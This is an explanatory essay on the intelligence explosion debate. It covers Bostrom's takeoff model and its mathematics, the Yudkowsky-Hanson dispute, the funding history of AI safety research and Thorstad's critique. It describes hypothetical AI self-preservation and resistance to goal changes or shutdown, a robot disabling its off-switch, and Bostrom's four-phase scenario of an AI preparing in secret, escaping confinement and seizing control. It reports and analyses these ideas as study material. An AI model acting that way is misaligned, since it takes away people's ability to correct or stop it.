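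The thesis is only about what is possible, so it refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be kind but doesn't show that developers are likely to build an unkind one. To argue that they are, Bostrom claims, with little support, that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

The instrumental convergence thesis is a way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Bostrom lists five intermediate aims that many intelligent agents are likely to share:

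- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent resists changes to its final goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning helps with most tasks.
- Better technology.
- More resources.

Bostrom credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 described such tendencies as "basic drives" of advanced AI. For software, keeping its goals matters even more than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine and carry on. An agent might still change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because an unimportant goal took up too much storage.

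Together, the two theses imply that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have some reason to resist correction and to acquire resources, including those people need. This makes Good's condition that the machine be docile look much harder to meet. Researchers had no systems on which to test these claims until the 2020s.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these claims about motives with an account of growth. Bostrom never sets out the whole argument as numbered premises, so *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism community, reconstructs it in that form. The reconstruction starts with the claims that superintelligence is likely within decades to centuries, and that some superintelligent agent is then likely to gain a decisive advantage over every other power on Earth.

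In the book, Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches an average adult who has access to present-day information and technology. The machine later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and the takeoff ends when it far exceeds that. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to try out policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so humanity's fate depends on what people prepared beforehand. Bostrom admits that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff, but he still thinks a slow one is improbable.

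His reason is an equation for the growth of a system's intelligence $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is optimization power, the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Intelligence grows fast if the effort is large or improvement is easy. Bostrom calls the expression qualitative, since nobody has units for any of the three quantities.

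Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low around the human level, for several reasons. Developers can buy more hardware immediately, and for a program that runs on a single PC, a million dollars would buy a thousandfold increase. A machine that could read with understanding at computer speed might absorb the Library of Congress in weeks. AI might lack one key insight for years, then move well past human level as soon as someone finds it. He also borrows Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks wide to us but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so a steadily improving machine might cross it in a month or so.

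A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, found the case weak, arguing that spare hardware and unread libraries offer one-off gains that AI had probably already used up. Bostrom's wording supports the objection, because his point about reading applies only to an AI that reaches human level before absorbing the material. Today's language models read much of the internet during training, long before they match people at most tasks. Bostrom also conceded that the first human-level AI might need a supercomputer that would be expensive to duplicate.

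Bostrom also argues that the effort put into improving the system will grow. At first people do most of the work, and they work harder as the system shows promise. At a point he calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than everyone else put together. From then on, any gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

### The worked example

The book illustrates this with a simple model. Before the crossover, people apply a constant amount of effort and the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. If constant effort produces steady doubling, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion as intelligence rises, so $R = 1/I$. At the crossover the system's own effort equals the outside effort, and after that it grows with $I$. Measuring intelligence so that $I = 1$ at the crossover,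 the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c(1+I)I, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{18} \text{ per month}$$

The 1 inside the bracket stands for the outside effort, the $I$ beside it for the system's own effort, and the last $I$ for falling recalcitrance. Separating the variables and integrating from $I = 1$ gives the number of months it takes to reach any level:

$$t = 18 \log_2 \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

For a doubling, the fraction is 4/3 and the time is 7.5 months. As $I$ grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and the time approaches 18 months, so intelligence is infinite at month 18. Both times match Bostrom's book. A thousandfold rise takes 17.97 months, about 19 hours less than 18 months. Bostrom gives 17.9, which must be 17.97 with the last digit cut off, because the rise is only about 260-fold at exactly 17.9 months.

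The infinity comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays at its crossover value, the last $I$ disappears, the equation is $dI/dt = c(1+I)$, and the solution is

$$I = 2^{\,1+t/18} - 1$$

This is finite at every date and settles down to ordinary exponential growth, doubling every 18 months. Bostrom makes the same point in the book with a simpler version that leaves out the outside effort. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) considers the case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, for instance because the easy discoveries come first. The extra effort and the extra difficulty then cancel out, and growth is roughly linear. The table applies all three assumptions to Bostrom's set-up.

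| Intelligence reached | Recalcitrance falls ($R = 1/I$) | Recalcitrance constant ($R = 1$) | Recalcitrance rises ($R = I$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 100 | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 | 17.97 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |
| Infinity | 18 months | never | never |

In every column the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, but the outcomes range from a year and a half to 2,000 years, so self-improvement alone does little to determine the timescale.

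Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by the historical trend, but the inference works only if the effort behind that trend was roughly constant. In fact, keeping computing on its trend has taken more and more labour and capital. If effort grew as fast as capability, the same 18-month doubling implies constant recalcitrance, and the model belongs in the middle column. Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration and expected physical limits to stop the growth eventually. Still, Thorstad later objected to the support that Bostrom and Chalmers gave for sustained acceleration, and Ord notes that recent models of self-improvement still commonly use differential equations of this kind.

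Benthall is less convincing when he claims that Bostrom ignored rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses it several times, and argues that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that effort grew quickly enough. Benthall also argues that one central skill, prediction, resists self-improvement. A system that predicts by updating on evidence can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware, but it can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data. Beyond that, it needs more data and machines from the outside world. This is a good argument against a program becoming superintelligent by rewriting its own code in isolation. It is weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which the system can acquire more data and machines.

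### From a lead to control of the world

The speed of an AI takeoff matters to Bostrom partly because it affects how many projects finish together. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. To estimate typical leads, he looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first human in space, and found gaps of one to 60 months. If a takeoff lasted a few days, the winner would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started, but many projects would be under way at once if it lasted several decades.

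A moderate takeoff might or might not leave one project far ahead. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished. The models in the table show that the gap also depends heavily on recalcitrance. If two projects follow the same curve six months apart, the follower is at 3.8 when the leader reaches 1,000 if recalcitrance is falling, but at about 790 if it is constant, which is a gap similar to those between ordinary companies.

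Bostrom also asks whether the winner would use its advantage to form a singleton, his term for a world with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be anything from a world democracy to a tyranny or an AI. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom thinks human groups hold back because they rarely risk everything for a larger gain, they follow rules and social roles, they are unsure what would happen, conspirators have to fear one another, and war brings heavy losses. A unified AI might have none of these inhibitions, and with enough of a technological lead it could win with few losses.

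His takeover scenario has four phases. Programmers build a "seed" AI that can improve itself with their help. It becomes better at AI design than they are, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then prepares in secret, using skills such as strategy, hacking and persuasion, and escapes any confinement. Finally, it acts openly once people can no longer stop it. The scenario shows how a hostile superintelligence could win, but its hostility is a separate assumption. The comparison with nuclear weapons establishes only that the AI *need not* share our reasons for restraint.

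### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether one project could pull far ahead of the others, first in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. The collected exchange is known as the *AI-Foom Debate*, after their word for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.

Yudkowsky wrote up his side in a 93-page technical report. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) describes the report as explaining an open problem, because hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. The problem is how much more thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to improve minds, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

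Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Our brains are more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference within several million years, a small part of the history of animal brains. He reasoned that if better minds had become rapidly harder to make, the later improvements should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. This assumes that selection for intelligence stayed about equally strong. If language and tools made intelligence more useful, selection may have become stronger, and the evolutionary record would then be weak evidence about how hard the improvements were. Yudkowsky also thought Good's condition was stricter than necessary, because the feedback could begin before a machine surpassed people at everything. And he warned against relying on known limits, since a mind smarter than ours would look for gaps in our knowledge.

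In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky also argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which would be a strange coincidence. Mathematically, this is true only in the very long run. In Moravec's growth equation, a thousandfold rise takes 14 years with an exponent of 1.1, 20 years with an exponent of 1, and 29 years with an exponent of 0.9. Over the range that matters for catastrophe, a fairly wide band of exponents gives growth slow enough for people to follow.

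Hanson thought economic growth could become much faster, but he doubted that this growth would happen inside one project. He has modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do skilled work, and found that it might double in size within months, whereas the present world economy takes about fifteen years. Farming and industry both sped up growth enormously, but no single village or firm took over the whole economy, because ideas spread and people traded. In Hanson's view, a capable mind depends less on a few deep insights about its design than on a vast stock of particular knowledge, which no small team can produce faster than the rest of the world.

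Yudkowsky answered that firms and nations have never been able to redesign the brains that do their thinking, whereas an AI could redesign its own. This is a real difference, but it supports a single winner only if the redesign produces large gains before rivals copy it. Hanson made the same objection to Bostrom's book. Its diagram of the takeoff shows flat lines for human and world ability, which makes sense only if the leading project shares none of its advances and everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime.

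Hanson expected many AIs and no single ruler, so he thought that existing tools such as law and contracts might work. In his commentary on Chalmers, he compared the conflict between humans and machines to the one between generations, which societies manage partly through these tools, with the old paying the young and expecting some loyalty in return. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer far more powerful machines, and that such machines might have little reason to respect human law unless their values were already close to ours.

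## 2005 to 2024: technology fortunes and university research

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford, mostly on money that was not given for AI research. The donor was James Martin, who had made a fortune as a writer and consultant on computing. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford over £70 million, its largest gift up to then. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard that Martin planned to pay for research on the future and made a case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid to set up Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

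### The Oxford and Cambridge centres

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was tiny at first. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its researchers, puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million to study whether insurers that all rely on the same risk models might fail together. Individuals gave about £760,000. The total was about £4.2 million in eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year.

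With so little money, the institute could employ only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Martin, the founding donor, paid for the researchers' time, but they came to focus on AI themselves, almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Martin's second grant, for the study of long-range technological change, also paid for the well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs.

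In 2012 Cambridge gained a similar institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and contributed early funding. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. In 2014 Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which distributed the first large sum specifically for AI safety research.

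### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk, already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, attended and then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. Fortune (2015) counted the grants among Musk's "far-out projects", alongside his proposed Hyperloop transport system.

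Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 of them. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the final total at $6.5 million, so some of the planned money was apparently never paid out. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, over a quarter of the total.

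Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the extra money was needed. Musk had capped the first round at $6 million and required the institute to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects drew only on the first year's money, so funding any of them made it hard for the institute to spend the full sum. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the reviewers had judged among the strongest.

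GiveWell was pleased with the results but listed several problems. The rules capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its running costs, at 15%, and the organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought that small budgets and long application forms may have driven away some strong teams at leading institutions, which might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented. Deep learning is the technique behind the leading AI systems of the 2020s, so the first organised funding for AI safety somewhat neglected the technology where safety research was most needed.

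GiveWell also disclosed that several of its staff had personal ties to the applicants. Nick Beckstead, an analyst who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI and was a friend of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition from FHI. The executive director of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and MIRI had submitted two proposals. Critics later asked whether such ties had biased the research.

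Only a minority of the grants funded work on an intelligence explosion. Others paid for work on autonomous weapons, the economics of automation, and software that can explain its decisions. Some were very small. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310 for a year's work on forecasting AI, enough for a part-time researcher.

Two of the projects on self-improving AI addressed how an AI could know that a modified version of itself was safe. An AI that modifies itself only when it can prove the new version is safe cannot foresee everything a more capable successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's own proofs. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system could "prove" that any action was safe, so the AI cannot fully justify trusting a successor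 that reasons as it does. One project planned to build toy programs that used partial solutions to this problem. The other, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, dropped the requirement of proof in advance and proposed that the AI make small, reversible modifications and test them against experience. Either approach would matter if recursive self-improvement arrived, whether or not it was explosive.

### From a donation to a published paper

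One grant of $342,727 went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) describes his proposal to study what happens when a machine becomes better at pursuing an objective that doesn't match what people want, and to build a mathematical framework in which the machine learns the right objective.

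The main result came from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions, but a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not conclude that it wants coffee itself. The paper therefore models a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The human knows a parameter $\theta$ that describes this reward. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over $\theta$ and has to learn more from what the human does.

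The paper's example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that the human very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ is below one half and make 90 more, and the 92 staples would be worth 46.9 in all. If the human instead makes one of each, at a cost of 0.02, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Making one of each is therefore better whenever

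$$92(1-\theta) < 51 \quad \text{and} \quad 92\,\theta < 51, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \tfrac{41}{92} < \theta < \tfrac{51}{92}$$

So the best human strategy is to teach, even though a robot trained in the usual way assumes the human is simply doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation, with algorithms playing both the human and the robot. The robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable by watching a demonstration. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, it did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after the most efficient ones.

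A follow-up paper about off-switches, which Kumar also describes, made the connection with superintelligence. A robot that is certain of its objective will disable its off-switch, which is Bostrom's point about self-preservation. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a human reaching for it probably means the robot's plan is bad. This seems an advance on hoping for a docile machine, but the incentive lasts only while the robot is uncertain, and a very capable learner might not stay uncertain for long. Russell told Kumar that people "don't have to know what we want", but the human in the 2016 model knows exactly what they want.

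Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank the Future of Life Institute, DARPA (the US military's research agency) and two Berkeley centres in their acknowledgments, so Musk was not the paper's only funder. The paper cites Bostrom on the long-term importance of the problem, but its argument does not otherwise depend on an intelligence explosion. The same grant record lists two other papers and a graduate course that drew about 20 PhD students, who later held weekly meetings. The meetings may have mattered as much as the theorems, since there were so few people in the field.

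### The largest funder's reasons

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it), and tractability (how much a donor could achieve). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, made AI a major priority in 2016.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause to be extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. Karnofsky's main reservation had been tractability, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. That changed after Karnofsky found technical problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop a learning system from tampering with the signal that rewards it. Karnofsky also reasoned that even if this work failed, funding it would train people who might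 be useful later.

The argument about importance depends on multiplying a small probability by a very large outcome. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within 20 years, but was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. The chance of a catastrophic accident did not seem high to Karnofsky either, given that people would take precautions.

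Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose that the 10% estimate is right, that such AI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that $20 million of research would remove a thousandth of that danger. The expected benefit is then 37,000 lives, or 1 in 200,000 of the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, at about $540 each. If the research removes only a millionth of the danger, the cost is $540,000 a life. Nobody could tell whether research would remove a thousandth or a millionth of the danger, so the conclusion depends heavily on a guess. Karnofsky did not publish a calculation like this, and described the decision as a bet that might fail.

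The idea of an intelligence explosion played a minor part in GiveWell's and Karnofsky's reasoning. In 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommended Bostrom's book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing all of it. GiveWell called the speed of the move from subhuman to superhuman AI "highly uncertain", and noted that chess programs took decades to get from strong amateur play to beating everyone. A year later Karnofsky wrote that rapid and unexpected progress could *amplify* the risks by leaving society less time to adapt. His definition of transformative AI was deliberately loose, so a system that only sped up science would qualify. About half of his concern was misuse by governments or terrorists, which requires neither misaligned AI nor a single dominant system.

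Thorstad is still right that the singularity hypothesis helped attract donors. Bostrom's scenario made the subject vivid, and GiveWell pointed readers to it. But Open Philanthropy's published case would hold even if AI growth turned out to be merely fast. It would be weakened more if transformative AI were a century away, since Karnofsky wrote that the cause would have had a lower priority without a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

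Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence for the 20-year estimate was weak. He distrusted surveys of experts, who mostly answered off the cuff, and relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. To check his views, he asked to talk to 35 other AI researchers, deliberately including sceptics, and had talked to 25 when he wrote. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, though a few prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk.

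By 2017 Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on AI. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) divided the field into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI will reliably do what we want, and strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors will react to it. Neither definition includes the speed of self-improvement.

### What the larger grants bought

The table lists the main grants from 2005 to 2021.

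| Year | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | James Martin's Oxford school | FHI, Oxford | £2.5 million | Founding the institute, then research on future technology |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Research grants |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | More grants in the same round |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years | A new AI safety centre |
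| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support, with a board seat |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI, Oxford | $2.0 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI, Oxford | Up to £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown | $55 million over five years | A centre on technology and security |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Berkeley | $12.0 million over five years | Renewal |
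| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in cryptocurrency | Unrestricted |

The 2016 grant to Berkeley paid to set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell led. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) traces the grant partly to the Future of Life Institute, which had helped persuade Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy expected an academic centre to make the subject respectable in computer science and easier for students to enter. It regarded Russell as more focused on these risks than any comparably senior academic it knew of. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but without more money he would probably not have announced a centre.

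Open Philanthropy also recorded a prediction, which few donors do. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The 2021 renewal, which Good Ventures lists at $11,955,246, more than doubled the annual funding, which suggests the funder was satisfied.

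Open Philanthropy also funded individuals. It gave the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang about $1.3 million from 2017 for research on making machine learning reliable. In 2018 it started a fellowship for doctoral students in AI, committing about $1.1 million over five years to the first seven fellows. From 2022 it paid people to organise student groups on effective altruism and related causes, including AI safety.

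Open Philanthropy eventually became FHI's most important funder. It lists eight grants to the institute totaling about $20.4 million, several times FHI's funding in its first decade. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the largest grant as a £6 million commitment, with further funds for recruiting staff, and says it was the biggest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Bostrom compared humanity's technology to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to an unsteady foal, and called the gift "a nice apple specifically for the foal."

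At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. Its researchers published at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance there in 2017, reasoning that a technical solution would be of little use if nobody had to adopt it. A two-year scheme for young researchers and a set of doctoral scholarships followed in 2018. By then existential risk had become an academic subject with its own jobs. Not all of the money came from technology fortunes. The European Research Council gave €2 million for work on making decisions under deep uncertainty, and the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million to a Cambridge-based centre on the future of intelligence, which opened in 2016.

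### Cryptocurrency and FTX

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made by far the largest single gift. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent him about half of all the coins without being asked. In May 2021 he gave a large share of them away, and the Future of Life Institute valued its portion at about $665 million. Selling that many coins would push the price down, so the gift was really worth less, but still far more than Musk's $10 million. In 2015 GiveWell had considered the institute's reliance on volunteers somewhat risky. The institute now has more than 35 full-time staff, and it set up PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in Buterin's name for research on existential risk from AI.

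In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. It was inspired by longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. The goal was to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year. Beckstead, who had handled Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI, ran the fund. By autumn it had committed about $160 million to causes that included AI safety and preventing pandemics.

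In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund took the unusual step of offering prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. It estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AI that could do essentially all human work arrived by 2070. Nobody collected the top prize. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised, and FTX went bankrupt the next day. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later.

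The collapse also hurt organisations that had already received FTX money, because the bankruptcy lawyers sought to recover it for FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return almost $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants and funded some of them, which made the field depend even more on one donor.

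### Philanthropy against government and industry

These sums are large for a philosophy department but very small compared with spending on AI. In 2015, by GiveWell's count, MIRI and FHI each spent about $1 million a year, and the Future of Life Institute's grants added a little over $2 million a year. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research that year, roughly 250 times that total. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for about $500 million in 2014, and OpenAI's backers, including Musk, pledged $1 billion in December 2015. Karnofsky quoted a prominent researcher's guess that industry had put more into AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s.

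In 2017 the OpenAI grant alone was worth $10 million a year. McKinsey estimated that large technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, mostly on research and deployment. By 2023 the two biggest regular donors, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, were together giving around $100 million a year for AI risk and related work. Tallinn reported $44 million of grants that year and $51 million in 2024. In 2023 US civilian agencies spent about $1.8 billion on AI research, and private investors put about $96 billion into AI companies worldwide. Investment is not the same as research spending, but by any measure the donors funded a very small share of AI work. Larger grants, and donations from people who had become rich at AI companies, came after 2024.

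### The end of the Oxford institute

FHI still had a willing donor when it closed. Much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift depended on hiring. Open Philanthropy said it had committed $12,250,810 and would give the rest as the institute recruited. The institute belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had limited capacity to process appointments and then froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. A large part of the grant remained unspent.

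Sandberg blames the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also attributes the closure to the faculty's decisions, but relies on statements from FHI. Sandberg admits that his account is not unbiased, and the faculty may have seen things differently.

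The case shows that a donor has limited influence over a university centre, even when the university welcomes the money, because the university employs the staff. Independent nonprofits employ their own staff, and several former FHI researchers went on to start or join them. Dafoe's governance team, by then the institute's largest, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and continues as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

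## 2022 to 2025: the dispute over the growth assumption

While FHI was unable to hire, the philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, was attacking the growth assumptions on which Bostrom's scenario depends. He circulated *Against the singularity hypothesis* as a working paper in November 2022, and *Philosophical Studies* published it in May 2024. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 abstract and "undersupported" in the published version. The weaker word fits the paper better, because he argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion haven't given good enough reasons to expect one, not that one is impossible.

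Earlier critics had mostly argued that general intelligence is a confused idea, or that machines would not reach human level any time soon. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the idea is coherent and that machines will reach human level soon, so improvements in AI systems don't by themselves weaken his criticism.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He thinks it is an "extraordinary" claim that growth will carry machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, meaning that the claim is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it. If someone starts by giving it a 1% chance, evidence that is ten times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false raises this to only about 9%. To reach 50%, the evidence has to be about a hundred times more likely.

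The 1% figure is the weak point. In the online discussion of *Summary*, a digest of the paper for effective altruists, one reader objected that economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the very long run, so expecting that pattern to continue is hardly extraordinary. Ord mentions similar work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size over the last million years. But the same history might instead consist of a few jumps between steady growth rates, such as those Hanson attributes to farming and industry. Thorstad also points out that population growth eventually slowed.

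Thorstad's best-documented reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so a dollar of research bought roughly half as much growth as before.

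Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked across a range of industries, products and firms. Their example closest to AI is computer chips. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, held between 1971 and 2014 only because companies kept adding people and money.

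Part of the slowdown comes from the time people need to master a growing body of knowledge, and using AI researchers would help because AI is good at that. But Thorstad argues that the rest of the slowdown comes from the problem itself, so AI researchers would face it too. Even a small effect compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If each doubling takes 10% more work than the last, the twentieth takes about six times as much as the first.

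The argument about bottlenecks comes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a share $p$ of a job can go infinitely fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole job goes at most $1/(1-p)$ times faster. Speeding up nine-tenths of the work therefore gives at most a tenfold gain, and a thousandfold gain is possible only if at least 99.9% of the work can be sped up. Thorstad suggests several possible bottlenecks. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, so these may already be close to optimal. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

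This is a good argument against a runaway process, but growth may still be alarming unless the bottleneck is tight. Suppose AI capability doubles every year, later doublings are no harder, and bottlenecks limit the speed-up of research to a factor of ten. At that limit, capability would double ten times in one year, a thousandfold rise.

The fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors are about ten atoms wide, so making them smaller runs into quantum effects. Packing more of them onto a chip makes it overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles. Bostrom said that growth must end somewhere, and nobody in the dispute denies it. They disagree about whether it will end before or after a thousandfold rise. The evidence about chips does little to settle this if the growth comes from better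 software running on existing chips. The limit would then be how efficient an algorithm can be, which nobody knows.

The last reason is that large increases in computing power seem to produce only modest increases in ability. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each area, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and Thorstad asks advocates to explain what that could mean.

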